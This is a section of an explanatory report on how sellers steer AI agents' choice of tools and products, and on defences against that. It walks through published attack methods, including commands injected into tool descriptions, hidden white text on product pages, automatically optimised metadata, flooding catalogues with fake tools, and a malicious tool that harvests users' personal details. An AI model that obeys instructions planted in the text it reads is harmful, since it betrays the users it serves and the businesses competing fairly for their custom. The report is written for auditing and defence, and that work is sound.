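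These policies do not rule out the kind of steering that Wu and colleagues tested. A travel site that builds an assistant on Claude or GPT writes its own system prompt and can name its sponsors there. OpenAI has also begun testing "Sponsored Agents". *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes them as business-sponsored agents that a user can talk to after clicking an ad. The user chooses to enter that conversation from a labelled ad, but the answers come from an agent that the business sponsors. An auditor should test these agents separately from ChatGPT's ordinary answers.

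## Testing how far sellers can manipulate an agent's choice

Sellers can also influence an agent without paying its operator, because they write the tool descriptions and product pages it reads. Researchers have tested how far a seller can exploit this, using methods ranging from adding one boastful sentence to filling a catalogue with fake tools.

### What the seller controls and knows

An auditor should first write a threat model that states what the seller can change, what it knows about the agent, and whether a search must return the seller's tool before the model sees it. A seller that can see how often agents call its tool will probably influence their choices more effectively than one that can't.

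*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studies a seller in an online marketplace that can rewrite its tool's name and description but not the parameter list. The seller sees every rival's metadata, a sample of users' requests, and how often agents call its tool compared with rивals' tools, but it may not know which model the agents use. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studies a seller with much less access. This seller knows which task it wants its tool chosen for, such as answering weather questions, but it cannot see the catalogue or send requests to the agent. It has to test its attack on a stand-in, for which it supplies its own model, retriever, requests and rival tools.

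Many tests put the seller's tool directly into a short menu, so their results apply to small menus or to tools that a search has already found. In a large catalogue, the agent won't call a tool that the search misses, however persuasive its description is.

Success rates also need a baseline. An agent with no preference would choose a new tool in 20% of runs if there were four equivalent alternatives, but in 50% if there were only one. A 60% success rate is therefore a large gain in the first case and a small one in the second.

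Some of these studies involve a seller that wants more business, and others an attacker whose tool steals data. Both can use the same wording. But a tool that steals data harms the user even if the agent didn't pass over a better tool to call it.

### Promotional wording

Faghih and colleagues tested a mild manipulation, adding a few words to a tool's description. They gave models two copies of the same tool, edited one copy's description, and ran every request with the copies in both orders. The most effective addition was a sentence that praised the tool and urged the model to use it. With that sentence added, GPT-4.1 used the edited copy correctly in 78% of cases and the original in 11%. Across ten models, the averages were 82% and 7%. OpenAI's o4-mini reasons before answering, but it still used the edited copy in 87% of cases and the original in none.

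The effect of other additions depended on the model. When a description was edited to say that the tool was actively maintained, GPT-4.1 used the edited copy in 80% of cases and the original in 19%. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 48% and 27%. Mentioning a well-known company or person led GPT-4.1 to use the edited copy 9 to 44% more often than the original, but had almost no effect on Qwen. A seller that knows which model an agent uses can therefore choose wording that works on that model.

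More promotion did not always help. A description that combined six kinds of edit beat the original by 56% to 18% on average, a smaller lead than the single sentence had. With o4-mini, it won by only 45% to 38%.

The test is also flawed because the copies' names ended in 1 and 2. Sneh and colleagues found that this difference alone could strongly affect which of two identical tools a model chose. Part of the position bias that Faghih and colleagues measured with identical tools may therefore have been a preference for the number 1. An auditor could easily use neutral names of similar length, which would be safer.

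### Automated rewriting

A seller can have a language model search for the best wording to get its tool chosen. In Sneh and colleagues' method, the model proposes a new name and description, and software counts how many of 100 requests go to the tool. The model uses the result to write another version. After ten rounds, the researchers keep the version with the highest selection share. They tested the method on the ten groups of five tools from *BiasBusters* and shuffled the order in which the tools were listed.

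The table compares this method with adding a fixed passage of praise and popularity claims to the original description. The selection shares are averages over all the tools.

| Model | Original description | Best of ten rewrites | Fixed promotional passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
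| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

On five of the six models, the fixed passage did better than ten rounds of rewriting. The true gap may be wider, because choosing the best of ten results favours lucky ones. If every version had a true share of 40% and the rounds varied independently, the best result would still average about 47% with 100 requests per round. An auditor can remove this error by testing the winning version again on new requests.

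The rewritten descriptions also worked on models that had not helped write them, though much better on some than on others. DeepSeek chose the target tool in about 60% of runs, whichever model had written the description, while Gemini and Llama mostly chose it in 20 to 40%. The method got the target tool chosen about 80% of the time with full information, and still about 60% of the time without any access to requests or rival tools.

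Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, let the attacker write the parameter list as well. A language model produces a batch of versions, and software gives each one a score:

V = p + λ(p − p₀)

Here p is the share of requests for which the agent picks the new version, p₀ is the share for its predecessor, and λ sets the weight given to improvement. With λ = 1, a version at 50% whose predecessor was at 30% scores 0.70 and beats one that has stayed at 60%. The highest-scoring versions become the starting point for the next batch, so the search favors wording that is still improving.

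The researchers tested four models in ten simulated settings, including finance and health care. When the attacker knew the agent's field and its tools, the agents called the malicious tool in 81 to 96% of cases. Without that knowledge, the rate was 83% for Gemma 3 27B and 77% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 39% for Qwen2.5 32B and 23% for GPT-4o mini. An attacker who knew the setting could get most of the effect without the elaborate search, since simply asking a model to write appealing metadata produced rates of 72 to 90%.

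These rates measure how often the agent called the malicious tool. They are not market shares, because a call to that tool doesn't necessarily mean that a rival lost one. The main results also don't include a version with a plain description, so they don't show how much of the rate came from the wording.

Each agent had an invented user's personal details and instructions not to disclose them. The malicious tool listed those details among its parameters, and the agents supplied nearly all of them whenever they called it. The three open models still completed the user's task in at least 97% of cases, so a real user might not have noticed anything wrong.

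### Winning the search as well as the choice

Shi and colleagues' method, ToolHijacker, must get a tool retrieved and then chosen, so the attacker writes the tool's description in two parts. The first summarises what users tend to ask for, so that the retriever finds the tool. The second tries to make the model choose it, often with explicit commands. Such commands are a form of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in outside text. The attacker improves the second part by testing variants on a stand-in model, using only five practice requests and four rival tools for each.

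One test on GPT-4o shows why both parts matter:

| Description | Retriever found the tool | GPT-4o chose it |
|---|---|---|
| First part only | 100% | 5% |
| Second part only | 65% | 63% |
| Both parts | 100% | 99% |

With the second part alone, GPT-4o chose the tool in 97% of the cases where the retriever returned it (63 out of 65). Nearly all the failures happened because the retriever did not return the tool. Older kinds of prompt injection succeeded in less than a third of runs with GPT-4o in the same setting, mainly because their text did not resemble the users' requests, so the retriever often missed them.

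The full test covered eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, and two catalogues, one of 199 tools and one of 9,650. GPT-4o chose the malicious tool in 96% of runs with the smaller catalogue and 85% with the larger one. An agent choosing at random from its shortlist of five tools would have chosen it in at most 20%. The attacker had practised only on Llama 3.3 70B, but the seven other models chose the malicious tool in 83 to 98% of runs with the smaller catalogue and 78 to 93% with the larger one.

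Practising on a weak stand-in, the much smaller Llama 2 7B, worked almost as well. In a test on a single task, it gave an average success rate of 95% across the eight models. The success rate stayed at 99% whichever of the four retrievers the target used.

### Descriptions that look ordinary

Open commands in a tool's description are easy to notice, so *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) looks for descriptions that get a tool chosen and also read naturally. The attacker imitates a particular legitimate tool and tests each description on a stand-in agent. The software records whether the stand-in chose the attacker's tool, the legitimate one, some other tool or none. It also measures how predictable the text is, since odd wording tends to be unpredictable. A language model then rewrites the description, using examples of earlier successes and failures. Preparing a description took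 about four and a half minutes per task.

The researchers compared the result with earlier methods on four models they had not used in the preparation. They also asked people to rank six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6).

| Method | Average success on new models | Average suspicion rank |
|---|---|---|
| Tag that marks text as important | 47.6% | 2.57 |
| Fixed rules for persuasive wording | 39.3% | 3.90 |
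| Mo and colleagues | 64.7% | 3.81 |
| Shi and colleagues | 67.7% | 2.68 |
| Dai and colleagues | 81.9% | 4.00 |
| Legitimate description | not applicable | 4.03 |

People found the new descriptions about as trustworthy as the legitimate one, so asking users to read and approve a tool's description would offer little protection. The success rate was 92% for GPT-5 on tools from real MCP platforms, and 75% for the newer Qwen3.8 27B.

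These rates are less dramatic than they look. In the main tests the agent saw ten tools, but apparently only one legitimate tool suited the request, so an agent with no preference between it and the imitation would have picked the imitation about half the time. A harder test included three suitable legitimate tools, which lowers that baseline to 25%. The agent still picked the imitation 76% of the time, which is better evidence that the wording gives a large advantage.

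### Crowding rivals out of the shortlist

A seller that can publish many tools may be able to keep its rivals out of the model's context. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) tested this on retrievers that compare the meaning of a request with the meaning of each tool's description. A language model wrote 10,000 candidate names and descriptions, each to suit a random sample of 20 requests. Software then picked the candidate that was close in meaning to the most requests, then the next best, and so on. It stopped when every request had at least five fake tools close to it, since the retriever returned five tools.

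In a catalogue of 11,759 tools, this took an average of 145 fake tools per task, or about 1.2% of the catalogue. The researchers tested them on requests they had not used to write the descriptions. Fake tools filled all five places for 91% of these requests, and the agents called a fake tool in about 95% of cases. Results were almost the same for agents using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, since a model can only choose from the tools it is shown. Adding 200 unrelated tools had success rates of 1% or less.

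Smaller numbers of fake tools also worked. With GPT-4o mini, five fake tools succeeded in 64% of cases and 25 succeeded in 93%. But with GPT-4o as the agent and ten fake tools in a small catalogue, crowding out succeeded in 77% of cases, the same rate as Mo and colleagues' method of persuasive wording.

The attack depended little on knowing which retriever was in use. With 30 fake tools and a retriever the attacker had not practised on, it succeeded 89 to 96% of the time. A longer shortlist weakened the attack somewhat. When the attacker planned for a shortlist of five tools and the retriever returned ten, fake tools filled the whole shortlist for only 52% of requests, though agents still called a fake tool in 80% of cases.

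This assumes that anyone can publish in the catalogue. Jawad and Brunel think this is realistic for open catalogues such as the official MCP Registry, where a publisher needs only a free account or a cheap web domain and faces no quota. A catalogue would be much harder to flood if a company approved each tool in it for its own agents.

### Hidden and optimised text on web pages

Sellers can put more text on a product page than in a tool description, including text that people cannot see. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested this on two live AI search services, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They published 50 web pages about invented products and added instructions to the model in tiny white letters on some of them.

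When Bing compared two invented cameras without hidden text, it always recommended both. After the researchers added hidden text to one camera's page, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. The gap arose because Bing recommended the other camera less often, so a tester who recorded only the manipulated product could have missed the effect. In another test, the invented cameras competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon. Hidden text raised the invented cameras' recommendation rate from 34% to 59%, about the same as the real cameras' 58%.

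The researchers mostly asked Bing to search their own website, because their pages would otherwise have ranked too low to appear. They report that the method also worked with more general requests. A real seller would first have to get its page into the search results, just as a tool has to be selected by the retriever before an agent can choose it.

They found similar effects with plugins, an early form of tool, on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Simple praise was not enough to change the models' choices, but extravagant claims about a plugin or its rivals were. Faghih and colleagues found that one sentence could be enough, but they compared two otherwise identical tools, so a small difference could decide the choice. The plugins differed more because they offered news from different sources.

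Nestaas and colleagues had four products compete and varied how many used hidden text to win recommendations. A seller did better by using it, no matter how many rivals already did. But as more sellers used it, the products received fewer recommendations overall, partly because Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by an action that leaves everyone worse off when all take it.

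In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) use an algorithm to choose text that promotes a product. The algorithm starts with a row of meaningless symbols in one field of the product's page and replaces them step by step, keeping changes that make the language model more likely to name that product first. It also shuffles the products at each step so that the text's effect doesn't depend on their order. The optimised text made the product much more likely to become the top recommendation.

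However, this algorithm needs access to the model's internal workings, so the researchers used open models such as Llama 2. They note that text from the same algorithm has worked against closed models in other kinds of attack, but they did not test a live search service. The text also tends to look like gibberish, which makes it easier to spot than Dai and colleagues' descriptions.

### Known brands and invented evidence

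New sellers may have a stronger motive to manipulate agents, because models tend to favour well-known brands. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. When the products had the same price, rating and ingredients, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

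This preference mostly worked as a tie-breaker. When the models compared two products and the invented brand had clearly better specifications, they chose it about 97% of the time. They still chose it 64% of the time when it had the smallest rating advantage tested, although Claude did so in only 22% of those cases.

The researchers then kept the specifications equal and added sales language to the invented brand's description. Authority language, such as a reference to a fictitious clinical trial, raised the brand's success rate from about 4% to 73%. Customer testimonials raised it to 51%, while claims of scarcity and other sales pressure raised it to only 10 to 13%. The authority language had the same effect as an extra 0.17 rating points or a 15% lower price.

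Stronger authority language did not work better on every model. Claude chose the invented brand in 14% of cases when the language was subtle, 55% when it was moderate and 9% when it was aggressive. GPT-4o mini's rate rose steadily with the strength of the language, from 15% to 93%. The same text could therefore help a seller with one agent and hurt it with another.

In the last experiment, the real brand's description stayed neutral while more and more of the nine invented brands used authority language. The final column shows the remaining recommendations divided among the brands that used that language.

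| Invented brands using authority language | Real brand's share | Share of each brand using it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | none |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

The gain almost vanished when all nine used the same technique, because their claims no longer set them apart and the models went back to recommending the familiar brand. Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, but the comparison is doubtful because the invented brands started with no recommendations and ended up very slightly better off, not worse. They also stress that an invented brand without authority language got no recommendations once a competitor used it, but that brand would have got none anyway.

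The real brand's advantage also depended on the retriever. In a small extra test, a retriever that compared meanings usually ranked the real brand near the bottom. When it sent the model only five of the ten products, the real brand was never among them.

### Honest description, exaggeration and deception

Chu and Hou divide authority claims into three groups: real certifications and published trials, vague phrases such as "clinically proven", and invented evidence. The same division works for tools. An honest description contains true statements that help an agent choose or use the tool. Exaggeration is praise that nobody can check. Deception includes false claims, hidden text, and tools that secretly do something besides the task.

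True facts and empty praise both raised a tool's share in Wang's tests, and truthful new titles sometimes raised sales in ACES, so we can't tell which group a description belongs to from the size of its effect.

It makes sense to encourage sellers to write for agents, because an agent may pass over a good tool with a vague description and choose a worse one. The Model Context Protocol recommends adding usage examples, which can help a model fill in the parameters. If every provider followed this advice, agents would have better information and no provider would gain an unfair advantage.

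Faghih and colleagues' results only partly support this argument. GPT-4.1 used a tool with an example added to its description 47% of the time, against 42% for the original, and Qwen2.5-7B used it 47% of the time, against 29%. But the two models handled about 80% and 76% of requests correctly, the same as when both descriptions were identical. The requests were simple, so examples may help more on harder tasks. An auditor should still check whether a fuller description improves the agent's work or only increases how often it chooses the seller's tool.

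Reading a tool's description is not enough to detect deception. Dai and colleagues' descriptions look ordinary, and the harm would come from what the tool does after the agent calls it. An auditor has to run the tool and compare its behaviour with its description. A provider can also change the description after a user has approved the tool, so the auditor should save a dated copy of it.

### From the laboratory to real markets

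Researchers carried out all these manipulations themselves, and none of the experiments measured how often real sellers use these methods. The tests on tools used simulated agents or copies of catalogues, and Dai and colleagues state that they uploaded no malicious tools. Nestaas and colleagues came closest to real conditions because they used live search services, but they created the pages and most of the products. They reported the problem to the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft acknowledged it and began building further protections.

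A lawful version of the practice is generative engine optimisation, which means writing product text so that AI systems recommend the product. Chu and Hou describe it as an emerging branch of marketing. An investigator looking for abuse could save the tool descriptions in a public registry every week and check whether agents call a tool more often after its wording changes. The investigator would need call records, which vendors and marketplaces hold.

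### Measuring the gain

To measure how a change of wording affects a tool's selection share, the tester compares the share before and after the change and keeps everything else fixed, including the rivals' metadata, the requests, the model version and the system prompt. Each request should run once with every rotation of the tool list.

Suppose that five equivalent weather tools compete for 200 requests. With five rotations, that makes 1,000 runs for each version of the description. The tool gets 18% of choices with its original description and 61% with a promotional one, a gain of 43 points. Sneh and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest possible gain:

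(61 − 18) / (100 − 18) = 0.52

With the promotional text, the tool gained about half of the choices it did not already have. Expressing the gain as a fraction of those choices makes it easier to compare tools that start from different shares, though the gain in percentage points better shows the extra business.

The tester should also try an honest rewrite, with clear and accurate information but no praise, to avoid attributing the whole gain to manipulation. If that version is chosen 40% of the time, then 22 of the 43 points could have come from better information alone. The other 21 points show how much promotion adds over honest description.

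Whoever writes the promotional text should not see the requests that measure its effect. Jawad and Brunel used 100 requests per task to build their attack and another 50 to test it. Also testing the text on models that were not used in writing it shows whether it would work on an agent the seller knows nothing about.

If the catalogue is large, the tester should record how often the retriever finds the tool and how often the model chooses it once found. Multiplying the two rates gives the tool's overall share of requests. A tool that the retriever finds for 50% of requests and the model then chooses 80% of the time has a share of 40%. If a new description raises the retrieval rate to 90% and leaves the model's rate unchanged, the share rises to 72%, and the whole gain comes from retrieval.

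The tester should also record the rivals' shares, because users may benefit if the promoted tool takes selections from an unreliable one but are harmed if it takes them from the best one. A final run in which every provider uses the same kind of promotion shows how much of the advantage would remain if rivals copied it.

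## Choosing technical defences for tool and product selection

An agent may choose a tool because it comes first in the list, because its seller wrote an enticing description, or because the agent's developer owns it. No single defence works against all of these influences, so a company should find out which ones affect its agent before paying for a defence.

| Defence | What it works against | Main cost |
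|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the list | Position bias | Less reuse of earlier computation |
| Filtering, then choosing at random | Position bias and preferences among equivalent tools | An extra model call, and more calls to poor tools |
| Rewriting descriptions neutrally | Promotional wording | Loss of useful details |
| Scanning descriptions | Open commands and other crude manipulation | False alarms and misplaced trust |
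| Allow-list with fixed versions | Fake tools, duplicates and unannounced changes | Review work and slower access to new tools |
| Neutral wrapper | Favouritism caused by the developer's wrapper | Loss of built-in features |
| Written vendor policy | Unwanted vendors in code | Upkeep and checking |
| Asking the user | Lasting choices that nobody noticed | Interruptions |

### Shuffling the list

Shuffling the list puts each tool in each position equally often, which removes position bias from the selection totals but leaves every other preference in place. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein et al.) rotated every list, and all seven models still favoured some providers.

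The main drawback of shuffling is slower responses, because a model can reuse earlier computation only if its context begins with the same text. An application can reduce the slowdown by shuffling once per conversation instead of at every request.

Always putting the developer's own service last is not a safe substitute, because it can make a model use that service more. In Catal and colleagues' tests of direct answers, Granite 4.0 H Small used IBM's service 21.9% of the time when it came first and 2.1% when it came last. But Nova Pro used Amazon's service 23.5% of the time when it came first and 46.7% when it came last.

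### Filtering, then choosing at random

An agent usually identifies which tools can do a task and picks one of them in a single step. Blankenstein and colleagues propose splitting this into two steps. A small model, Qwen3 14B, receives the request and the candidate tools and returns only the suitable ones. Ordinary software then picks one at random, and the agent sees only that tool.

In a test on 1,000 requests, each with eight candidates of which two to five were suitable, the filter returned exactly the right set for 69% of requests. Its precision (the share of returned tools that were suitable) was 0.996, and its recall (the share of suitable tools that it returned) was 0.886. With this remedy, GPT-4.1 mini's distance from equal shares fell from 0.338 to 0.108 across providers and from 0.422 to 0.079 across positions. The average of the two fell from 0.380 to 0.094, while chance alone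 would produce about 0.04.

The filter can still introduce its own bias. When only two tools were suitable, it returned both for 54% of requests and just one for nearly all the others. If it always dropped the same tool, the other would receive about 73% of the requests. Average recall can't rule this out, so an auditor should calculate recall separately for each tool.

The filter relies on sellers' own descriptions, so a dishonest seller could probably get past it. Random choice would limit that seller's gain. The imitation that Dai and colleagues tested against three legitimate tools would get 25% of requests, compared with 76% when agents chose freely. But random choice also guarantees that share to any harmful tool that passes the filter.

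### The duplicate-listing problem

Random choice also rewards sellers for listing the same tool several times. The following example is simple arithmetic, not an experimental result. Suppose that five sellers each list one weather tool, so that each receives 20% of requests. One of them then registers six copies under different names, while its four rivals still have one tool each. There are now ten tools, and the seller with six copies receives 60% of requests. With m copies against n other tools, its share is

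m / (m + n)

which approaches 100% as m grows. The copies need no persuasive wording, only descriptions that pass the filter.

Duplicates can also appear without bad intent. *From Docs to Descriptions* found 862 servers that three large MCP catalogues all listed, so an application that merges catalogues may list one server three times. It is less clear whether sellers already copy tools on purpose. Afsar compared the tool descriptions in a random sample of 400 servers and found no near-duplicates by different authors. But the sample came from a registry of 24,135 servers, so it would rarely include both copies of a duplicated tool.

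*Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* (Shin, Lee and Ok, 2021) analyses the same problem for platforms that learn from experience which option is best. A standard algorithm gives every registered item some trials, and the paper proves that a seller always gains under it by adding more copies, whatever its rivals do.

Their remedy is to choose the seller first and then one of that seller's items, so that copies do not bring extra trials. If the platform chooses sellers at random, copying no longer pays, but poor sellers keep their equal share forever. Shin and colleagues therefore give each seller a score:

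R + √(2 ln t / N)

Here R is the seller's average success so far, N is the number of calls it has received, and t is the number of calls to all sellers. The platform calls the seller with the highest score, then uses a similar score to choose among that seller's items. After 1,000 calls in total, a seller with 90% success in 400 calls scores 1.09, and one with 60% success in 20 calls scores 1.43. The second seller gets the next call because the platform knows less about it. With 60% success in 200 calls, it would score 0.86.

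Shin and colleagues proved that under this rule a seller cannot gain by copying. The seller might not lose anything by copying either, so they suggest a small fee for each item. The proof assumes that the platform knows which seller owns each item. A seller that registers six copies under six false identities would get around the rule, so a catalogue needs to verify its providers and allow each one a single entry per task.

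### Taking quality and price into account

Equal shares also waste calls on tools that do not work. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) tried to reach 179 remote servers listed in two public directories, and only 42.5% accepted a connection within five seconds. An application should test a tool before including it in a random choice.

Choosing tools in proportion to their reliability can improve results less than excluding the unreliable ones. Suppose that three tools succeed 95%, 90% and 50% of the time. Dividing calls equally among them gives an overall success rate of 78%. Dividing calls in proportion to reliability raises it only to 84%, because the worst tool still gets a fifth of them. Dropping every tool below 80% and dividing the calls equally between the other two gives 92.5%.

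The company can then choose among the tools that are reliable enough by comparing their cost per successful call, which is the price per call divided by the success rate. A tool that charges 1 cent and succeeds 95% of the time costs 1.05 cents per success, while one that charges 0.8 cents and succeeds 90% of the time costs 0.89 cents. If failures cause further losses, such as a missed flight, the company should add those to the calculation. It should also keep sending a few calls to the other tools in case they improve.

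Random choice makes little sense for products, because they differ in ways buyers care about. Instead, the model can turn the user's wishes into explicit requirements, and ordinary software can remove unsuitable products and sort the rest by price or whatever else the user named. This is similar to asking for a neutral comparison table, which nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations in the flight experiments. The method works only if the product data are correct and the user has said what matters.

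### Rewriting descriptions in neutral language

A company that wants to keep letting the model choose tools can first remove sales language from their metadata. Sneh and colleagues had the agent's own model rewrite every tool's description in an objective style before it chose one. The table shows how often the agent chose the promoted tool, averaged over six models. If it chose all tools equally often, each would be chosen 20% of the time.

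| Promoted description | No defence | Neutral rewriting | Neutral rewriting, with a seller who prepares for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed promotional passage | 65% | 27% | not tested |
| Best of ten automated rewrites | 56% | 39% | 48% |

Rewriting works well against plain boasting, but less well against a seller who tests wording until something works. When the seller tested its wording on an agent that already used the defence, most of the benefit disappeared. With Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, such a seller did as well as it had with no defence.

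The researchers rewrote only the descriptions, so a name such as "BestWeather" stayed, although they had found that names strongly affect the choice. A company could replace the names too, and could store each rewritten description and reuse it until the original changes, which would avoid an extra model call at every request. Someone should check the rewritten descriptions, because rewriting may remove a useful fact, such as the countries a forecast covers, or keep a false claim in more sober language.

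### Scanning for manipulated metadata

Scanners are good at finding crude manipulation but can miss subtler manipulation. Dai and colleagues tested five scanners, and three flagged every description that used a conspicuous tag to command the model. None flagged more than 4.25% of the team's own natural-sounding descriptions.

*Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous manipulation, in which the description also changes what the agent sends to the tool, such as which file it opens. On three sets of test cases, five scanners together caught 96 to 100% of the attacks that followed simple templates. They caught none of the strongest attacks in two of the sets and 18.7% in the third. The two sets with no detections apparently had fewer than 20 cases each, so the true detection rate could be somewhat above zero.

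Using several scanners is still worthwhile, because one often caught a crude attack that another missed. Each of the five flagged at most 1.3% of harmless descriptions. A sixth detector flagged 85 to 100% of them, probably because ordinary tool descriptions, like attacks, are written as instructions. A company should run any scanner on tools it already trusts before relying on it.

Adding more defences reduced the risk but did not remove it. When Dai and colleagues combined the scanners with three other protections, the strongest attack still succeeded in 51 to 81% of cases, depending on the test set. Retraining the model on examples of the attack cut the attack's success rate from 84% to 38%, but the model's score for choosing the right tool on ordinary tasks also fell, from 93.3% to 78.0%. Few companies would accept that loss of accuracy for an agent that looks up the weather, though some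 might accept it for one that handles payments.

Limits on description length are easy to apply and block some attacks. One limit cut the success rate of a method that relies on long descriptions from 81% to 31%. The strongest attack needed only about 70 tokens on average, so it would pass any practical limit.

Simple rules can also reject honest tools. Some scanners remove any tool whose description mentions another tool, because a seller could use the mention to steer the agent. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) points out that many mentions are legitimate, as in two-step verification, and that a description can steer an agent without naming another tool. It proposes isolating suspicious tools during planning so that their descriptions cannot affect how the agent uses the others.

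Predictability is another weak signal of manipulation. Sneh and colleagues measured how predictable each description was to a small language model. The manipulated descriptions were slightly more predictable on average than the originals, but the two ranges overlapped almost completely. Manipulated descriptions were also usually much longer, and combining length with predictability separated them from the originals better. A seller could probably learn to write descriptions that pass that test as well.

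### Certifying how often selection fails

A defence that works in a demonstration may fail when sellers adapt to it. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) presents a statistical test for this. The test adds five misleading tools to a catalogue of 300, and a retriever passes ten tools to the agent. After the agent chooses, a language model replaces the five misleading tools with new ones, taking that choice into account. A trial lasts up to ten rounds, and the agent passes only if it picks a suitable tool in every round.

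After 1,000 trials, the researchers calculate an upper bound, the highest pass rate reasonably compatible with the results. If 180 trials pass, the bound is about 20%. A low upper bound is strong evidence that the agent is unreliable under these conditions, but a high one does not prove that it is safe. An earlier version of the method, called ToolCert in *CAGE* (2026), gave lower bounds, which can support a claim of safety. Readers of such a certificate should check whether its bound is upper or lower.

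The four models tested were small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and chose a suitable tool for 71 to 77% of ordinary requests. After ten rounds, the bound was only about 20% both for useless tools with labels such as "[official]" and for near-copies that crowd the right tool out of the shortlist. Comparing this with the 71 to 77% exaggerates the damage, because choosing correctly ten times in a row is harder than doing so once. But with Llama 3.1 8B, even a single round reduced the bound sharply, from 81% with no added tools to 50% for the official-looking tools and 55% for the near-copies.

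The next table shows the ten-round bounds for the same model with five defences.

| Defence | Official-looking useless tools | Near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Removing near-duplicates before the search | 22% | 45% |
| Flagging suspicious phrases | 26% | 24% |
| Separating trusted from untrusted text | 24% | 27% |
| Training the model to resist injected commands | 30% | 33% |
| Rejecting text of unusual predictability | 23% | 39% |

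Removing near-duplicates more than doubled the bound for near-copies but barely changed it for official-looking tools. Flagging suspicious phrases helped little in these cases but more against tools that demanded administrator rights, where it raised the bound from 65% to 82%.

Yeon and colleagues also tested a shortlist that always included the right tool. The bound for official-looking tools rose only to 43%, and they conclude that curating a catalogue is not enough. But the misleading tools stayed on the shortlist, so the experiment did not test a shortlist without them.

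A company can use the same method on its own catalogue to compare models, retrievers or defences. The result covers only the kinds of misleading tool that the test generates, and a more skilled seller could do more damage than the test measures.

### Allow-lists, signatures and fixed versions

An allow-list limits which tools an agent may call. It is the most dependable protection against unknown sellers, because a tool the model never sees cannot influence its choice. It also works against favouritism, since the agents Catal and colleagues tested almost never used a service missing from their list.

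Reviewing every public tool is hardly possible. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected 67,057 servers from five registries in mid-2025. A company needs far fewer, and its staff can review 50 tools by hand. Whoever controls the list of approved tools strongly influences which vendors get business, so the company should write down its criteria, let vendors apply, and periodically reconsider rejected tools.

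A public registry can help by verifying publishers and requiring them to sign their tools. A digital signature lets users check who published a tool and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether its description is true. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes showing an agent only the tools that match the user's request. It acknowledges that a deceptive tool could still get through if it is authorised and fits the request, so signatures, isolated execution and monitoring remain necessary.

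A company's approval of a tool should apply only to a particular version. Otherwise the seller can submit an honest description and replace it later, or change what the tool does. The company should store a fingerprint of the approved metadata, a short code that changes whenever the text does, and block the tool if its current metadata no longer matches the fingerprint. It can check the code of software it runs itself in the same way. A remote provider can change its code without changing the metadata, so the company should also regularly send remote tools requests whose answers it knows. Requiring approval for each version delays security updates, so these need a faster review.

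### Limiting a developer's favouritism

Changing the wrapper is worth trying if the same model behaves differently without it. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 chose Anthropic's software kit far less often outside Claude Code. But a neutral wrapper does not remove preferences that come from the model. In VIBench, these preferences persisted even in an independent wrapper, and listing the alternatives did not consistently help.

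A company can state its preferred vendors in a project file that the coding agent loads at the start of each task. Catal and colleagues tested a narrower instruction, telling three models which vendor to use for the first file of a program. The models used that vendor in 85% of the closely related files, but in 64.5% of the later files that did separate jobs. In those later files, they used the named vendor 78% of the time when it belonged to their own developer's ecosystem and 58% when it belonged to a competitor's. When they used a different vendor, they chose one from their own developer's ecosystem 60% of the time.

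The instruction covered only the first file, so these departures did not violate it. A policy should therefore cover every kind of service, for example by naming one approved vendor each for storage, translation and payments. The company should also use software to search the finished code for imported libraries and block any change that introduces a vendor outside the policy.

An agent should ask the user before it opens an account, stores customer data with a new company, or adds a service that would take more than, say, two days to remove. Choosing the wrong weather service leads to one poor answer, but the wrong database may take weeks to replace. When it asks, the agent should show at least two alternatives in random order, with their prices and the work needed to switch later. If it asks about every small choice, users will start approving requests without reading them.

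### A plan for a company with 50 tools

A travel company might have an agent that can call 50 tools. Twenty of them have no substitute. The other 30 form ten groups of three equivalent tools, for jobs such as weather forecasts and currency conversion. The thresholds below are reasonable starting points rather than an established standard.

In the first week, the company should make an allow-list of the 50 tools, identify the owner of each one, remove duplicates and pin the versions. It should also shuffle the lists and start logging. These steps need no experiments, and they protect against the most serious risks.

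The company then measures a baseline. For each group, it collects 100 real requests, removes personal details, and runs each request with all three rotations of the list, for 300 runs per group and 3,000 in total. It also calls every tool with the same requests to measure how often each one succeeds and what it costs. If the agent's developer owns any of the tools, the company should run the same test on an unaffiliated model.

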